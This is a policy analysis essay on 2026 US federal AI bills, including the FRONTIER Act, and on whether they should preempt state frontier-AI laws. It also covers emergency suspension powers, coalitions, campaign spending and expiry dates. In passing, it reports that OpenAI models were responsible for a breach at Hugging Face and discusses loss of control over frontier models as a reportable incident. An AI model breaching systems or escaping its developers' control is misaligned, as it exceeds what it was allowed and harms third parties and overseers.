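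President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered burdensome and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. The order could not abolish those laws itself, because preemption needs a federal statute or a regulation based on one. Illinois passed its frontier AI law anyway, less than six months later.

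In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a federal AI law. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the framework would bar states from regulating AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States could still enforce general laws against fraud, protect children and consumers, decide where data centres may go, and control their own use of AI.

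### The federal bills of 2026

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with two more representatives from each party. The 269-page draft would have barred states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a document from Trahan's office that listed some of the state laws affected, including a California law that makes developers summarise their training data. According to the document, the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish this from preemption.

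On 23 July the same six members introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. It went to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI had disclosed that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face breach. One sponsor, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, said in a statement released by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

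By September, Senators Cruz, John Thune, the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a third proposal. They had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays this account from Reuters, which based it on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks.

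| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Senate draft (reported in September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Yearly revenue above $500 million, for the main duties on frontier developers | Training above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties at higher levels of revenue and AI spending | The most advanced capabilities, with no published measure |
| Federal powers | Fine developers up to $1 million a day for breaking safety requirements | Set minimum standards, license outside verifiers, fine developers, and suspend a model in an emergency | Impose a duty to design products to prevent catastrophe, and block the release of unsafe models |
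| Effect on state law | Bars laws that specifically regulate the development of models | Bars new duties on developers over disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports | Overrides state AI laws, to an unpublished extent |
| When preemption expires | After three years | Never | No expiry reported |

In some ways the FRONTIER Act is stronger than the state laws it would replace. SB 53 lets a developer write a safety framework with almost nothing in it, but under the FRONTIER Act a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements within 180 days. Large developers would need an independent audit every year. The largest would also have to hire a licensed verifier, who would judge whether each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

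The bill also counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if no one is hurt, so the Hugging Face breach would have been much easier to classify than it was under SB 53. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the sponsors shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. The post also welcomes a new spending test, meant to cover laboratories that earn little but spend a lot on AI. A laboratory that earns nothing would still be exempt from the heavier duties, because the test requires revenue of more than $50 million over three years as well as $1 billion in spending.

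The emergency power works in two stages. The Secretary of Commerce can first issue a provisional order that suspends a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer can also ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must publish written findings and renew them every 90 days. The developer can challenge the final order in court.

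This would be the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so it would limit the government as well as empower it. In June the Commerce Department had made Anthropic disable two models for 18 days. Under the bill, officials who ordered such a suspension because of an imminent catastrophic risk would have to give their preliminary reasons to the developer and to congressional committees. They would have to publish their reasons only if they issued a final order.

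### Gaps that states could not fill

The FRONTIER Act would preempt state rules on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. That is a narrower list than the June draft's, so some of California's December proposals might survive. The act would block AB 1's requirements that companies report more incidents and admit outside evaluators. But its list doesn't cover SB 27, which would limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research and which the June draft would clearly have blocked. A court could still strike down SB 27 if it decided that the state limit interfered with the federal scheme.

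The clause bars "new substantive obligations" without defining "new." The word might refer to obligations that states create after the bill passes, or to any that go beyond federal law. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the clause is aimed at the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. A court would start from the words of the statute, though, so companies and states could spend years arguing over which duties still apply.

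The preemption clause could also take effect before the matching federal duties do. Because it specifies no effective date, it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill, but large developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. During that year, California might be unable to enforce its requirement that companies follow the frameworks they already have, and the federal requirement would not yet bind them. Congress could close this gap by adding a sentence that keeps state duties in force until the matching federal ones begin.

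A harder problem is that the Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold but never lower it. If training methods keep improving at the pace Epoch estimated, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about a twentieth as much in three years, and a developer who trains a model with that ability then would have no duties under the bill. States could not make that developer report a loss of control either, because the ban on state reporting rules covers incidents involving any "AI model", however small. General laws, such as those on data breaches, would still apply.

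The FRONTIER Act keeps technical standards flexible by leaving them to verifiers instead of writing them into law, which King praises in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. But the bill gives nobody the power to revise the definition of a reportable incident, the same omission that hurt California, and it would stop the states from fixing the problem themselves.

### Who wanted what, and where the coalitions split

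The White House wanted preemption more than duties for companies. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House had been sceptical of any approach with strict requirements. Obernolte and Trahan offered developers a single national standard in exchange for such requirements. The president could therefore support the national standard, while many safety advocates could support the requirements.

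Developers mostly favoured one national standard but disagreed about what it should contain. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that in 2023 OpenAI called for the government to license powerful models. By 2025 the company was asking for relief from state rules. Anthropic's chief executive opposed the ten-year moratorium that year and proposed a federal transparency law instead. The June draft gave developers most of the preemption they wanted, yet industry groups were among its opponents, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

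Republicans were divided too. The Examiner reports that Trump officials supported preemption while activists on the left and right opposed it. It also reports that Chip Roy, a conservative representative from Texas, called it a "non-starter". Republican governors who want little regulation may still want to decide for themselves how much to regulate. Some also had laws to defend, such as Tennessee's law protecting musicians whose voices AI can imitate.

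Labour groups also opposed the June draft, though the 2025 moratorium had threatened them more. That moratorium would have covered state rules on software that chooses job applicants or monitors workers, whereas the 2026 House bills leave states free to regulate how employers use AI. Consumer and child-safety groups gained a similar concession. The FRONTIER Act expressly preserves state laws that protect minors from AI, so California could keep enforcing its law on companion chatbots.

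These exceptions shrank the coalition against preemption. In 2025 a parent worried about chatbots, a musician, a union and an expert on biological weapons all had reason to oppose the same clause. By July 2026 the sponsors had met many of the objections from parents, musicians and unions, leaving safety groups to decide whether stronger federal rules were worth the loss of state ones.

Safety groups disagreed. Brad Carson, a former Oklahoma congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake". His group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the June draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed its preemption clause. LawAI, a legal research institute, called that draft the best attempt at a federal framework so far but said Congress should not pass it. LawAI wanted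 narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The July bill moved toward both but removed the expiry date.

Some safety advocates then came to support the FRONTIER Act. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now conceded that the bill was not perfect but called it "the strongest federal frontier bill to date".

### Campaign money and the midterm elections

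Both sides also tried to change who sat in Congress. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees that favours a national framework over state rules and had more than $100 million in commitments. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, its main target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who wrote New York's frontier law, with plans to spend many millions of dollars on advertisements against him.

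In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that Carson helps run and that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Developers therefore paid for campaigns on both sides, so the contest was not simply between industry and the public. Anthropic has argued for safety rules since before these elections, but it also competes with OpenAI and might gain from rules it already follows.

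These sums don't measure how much influence the donors gained. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, judges that the industry's groups did poorly in the November elections and groups favouring safety did well, but that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won by wide margins across the country, so a group that had backed mostly Democrats would have looked successful even if its advertisements persuaded nobody. The results are evidence that money could not guarantee the industry a friendly Congress, but weaker evidence that voters chose candidates for their views on AI.

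Candidates may still respond to the threat of spending. A legislator who sees a rival attacked over an AI bill may decide not to sponsor one, and that decision would not show up in election results. After November, legislators have less reason to fear the industry's groups.

Democrats will control both houses from January. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even before the election, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but saw no quick path to a law. Later in September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a weak measure on electricity costs as the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the vote.

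The president can still veto whatever the new Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees this as a reason for Congress to write a light law that the president would sign. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, which favours limited government. The veto threat could also lead to a different bargain, in which Democrats get duties on developers and the president gets preemption.

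Without a federal agreement, the states will keep legislating. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the midterms to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, though the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. A stalemate therefore hurts developers who want one set of rules more than it hurts the states. Those developers now have a reason to accept stronger federal duties than they would have in 2025.

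### The argument for one national standard

Obernolte and Trahan made their case in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which also argued that a common framework would help the United States shape international standards. Supporters of a single standard usually begin with the cost of complying with different state laws. A developer cannot easily train one model for Illinois and another for New York, so it may have to follow the strictest rule on every point, and it has to pay lawyers to find out what that rule is. A small company may not be able to afford this, though a large one can.

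Supporters of state laws can reply that frontier laws have so far imposed little of this kind of cost on companies. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and the heaviest duties fall on a handful of large developers. This argument may become weaker in 2027 if California passes several of its December bills and other states do not. It also does little to address the cost of the far more numerous state laws on how businesses use AI, but the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those laws in place.

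Another argument against state laws is that they affect people in other states. If California forces a company to delay a model, people in Texas wait too, although they cannot vote in California. The country's largest AI companies are based in California, so its legislature could end up setting policy for everyone. But states have long regulated products made for a national market. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all of the farmers affected were in other states. A dangerous model can also harm people outside the state where it was built, so Texans may benefit from a Californian safety rule without having to pay for its enforcement.

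National security is the best argument for federal control. State officials usually lack access to classified intelligence, and they cannot negotiate with China. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the federal government should decide how to respond, and 50 separate shutdown powers could cause confusion. But this is a better argument for giving the federal government strong powers than for taking all powers from the states. A company can send the same incident report to Washington and to California. The FRONTIER Act itself would let state attorneys general receive reports and sue developers for breaking federal rules.

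### The argument for letting states experiment

States have acted faster than the federal government. California and New York had laws on companion chatbots while federal bodies were still asking questions, and three states had frontier AI laws before Congress had voted on one. Faster laws are not necessarily better, and the reporting trigger in California's SB 53, which passed quickly, failed its first serious test. But California can try to fix that trigger a year after the law took effect, and Congress has rarely revised a technology law so soon.

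Defenders of state lawmaking also say that the country learns by comparing different rules. If one state requires audits and another relies on fines, officials can see which works better. The three frontier laws allow little such comparison because they share one definition of a reportable incident. States would learn more if their laws differed more, but compliance would also cost more. Congress could reduce this conflict by standardising forms and deadlines while letting states choose different safety requirements.

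The states also insure the country against federal inaction. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Congress will respond within a year to a new danger, and a 50% chance that at least one large state will. If the two are independent, the chance that neither responds is

0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35,

compared with 0.7 if Congress has preempted the states. The figures are invented, and the two are not really independent, because a disaster that moved one legislature would probably move others. State laws might also make Congress feel less urgency. But these corrections would have to be very large to remove the benefit of having someone else who can act.

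Relying on state laws as insurance carries the risk that some will be unwise. A state could pass a badly designed moratorium that drives researchers away, and that one state's mistake would hurt every developer. This risk is a good reason for Congress to preempt particular laws that prove harmful, but a weaker reason to preempt laws that nobody has yet written.

### Expiry dates

The June draft's three-year limit was meant to make preemption easier for the states to accept. American experience suggests that temporary preemption becomes permanent. In 1996 Congress preempted several kinds of state law on credit reports until the beginning of 2004, then made the preemption permanent weeks before the deadline. In 1998 it barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, extended the ban repeatedly, and made it permanent in 2016. By the time each preemption was due to end, companies had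 organised their business around it and could describe its expiry as a tax rise or a burden.

The same could happen with AI. Developers would spend three years building systems around one set of federal rules and would then have a strong interest in keeping the states out, which is the kind of entrenchment Collingridge described. An expiry date alone therefore postpones the conflict, perhaps until the states are in a weaker position.

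An expiry date on the ban still matters because it determines who benefits if Congress does nothing. A ban with an expiry date returns power to the states unless both houses and the president agree to extend it, while a ban without one lasts until they agree to lift it. Congress finds it hard to pass any AI law, so the side that needs a new law will often lose. Removing the date from the July bill was therefore a large concession to developers, and it deserved more attention than it got beside the bill's tougher safety duties.

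The expiration date would also give developers a reason to make the federal law work. If companies hid incidents and the federal agency proved weak, Congress would find it harder to justify extending preemption. With permanent preemption, a developer that dislikes the federal rules can lobby Congress to underfund the agency without risking state regulation in its place.

A three-year ban on new state AI rules would deprive Congress of some of the evidence it would need when the ban expires. Nobody could say whether a stricter state law would have caught a danger that the federal law missed. Congress could keep part of that evidence by letting existing state laws continue alongside the federal one. It could also require an independent review, a year before the ban expires, of what the federal agency had learned and which incidents it had missed.

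A fixed date suits AI less well than it suits a technology that changes at a steady pace. Three years may be far too long if models keep improving at their recent pace, and needlessly short if progress stalls. Congress could add conditions that end preemption early, such as the agency missing its deadline for writing minimum standards, or a reportable loss of control bringing no federal response within 90 days. Developers would have one national standard as long as the federal government met its obligations, and if it didn't, states would get their powers back without having to persuade the same Congress that had failed to act.
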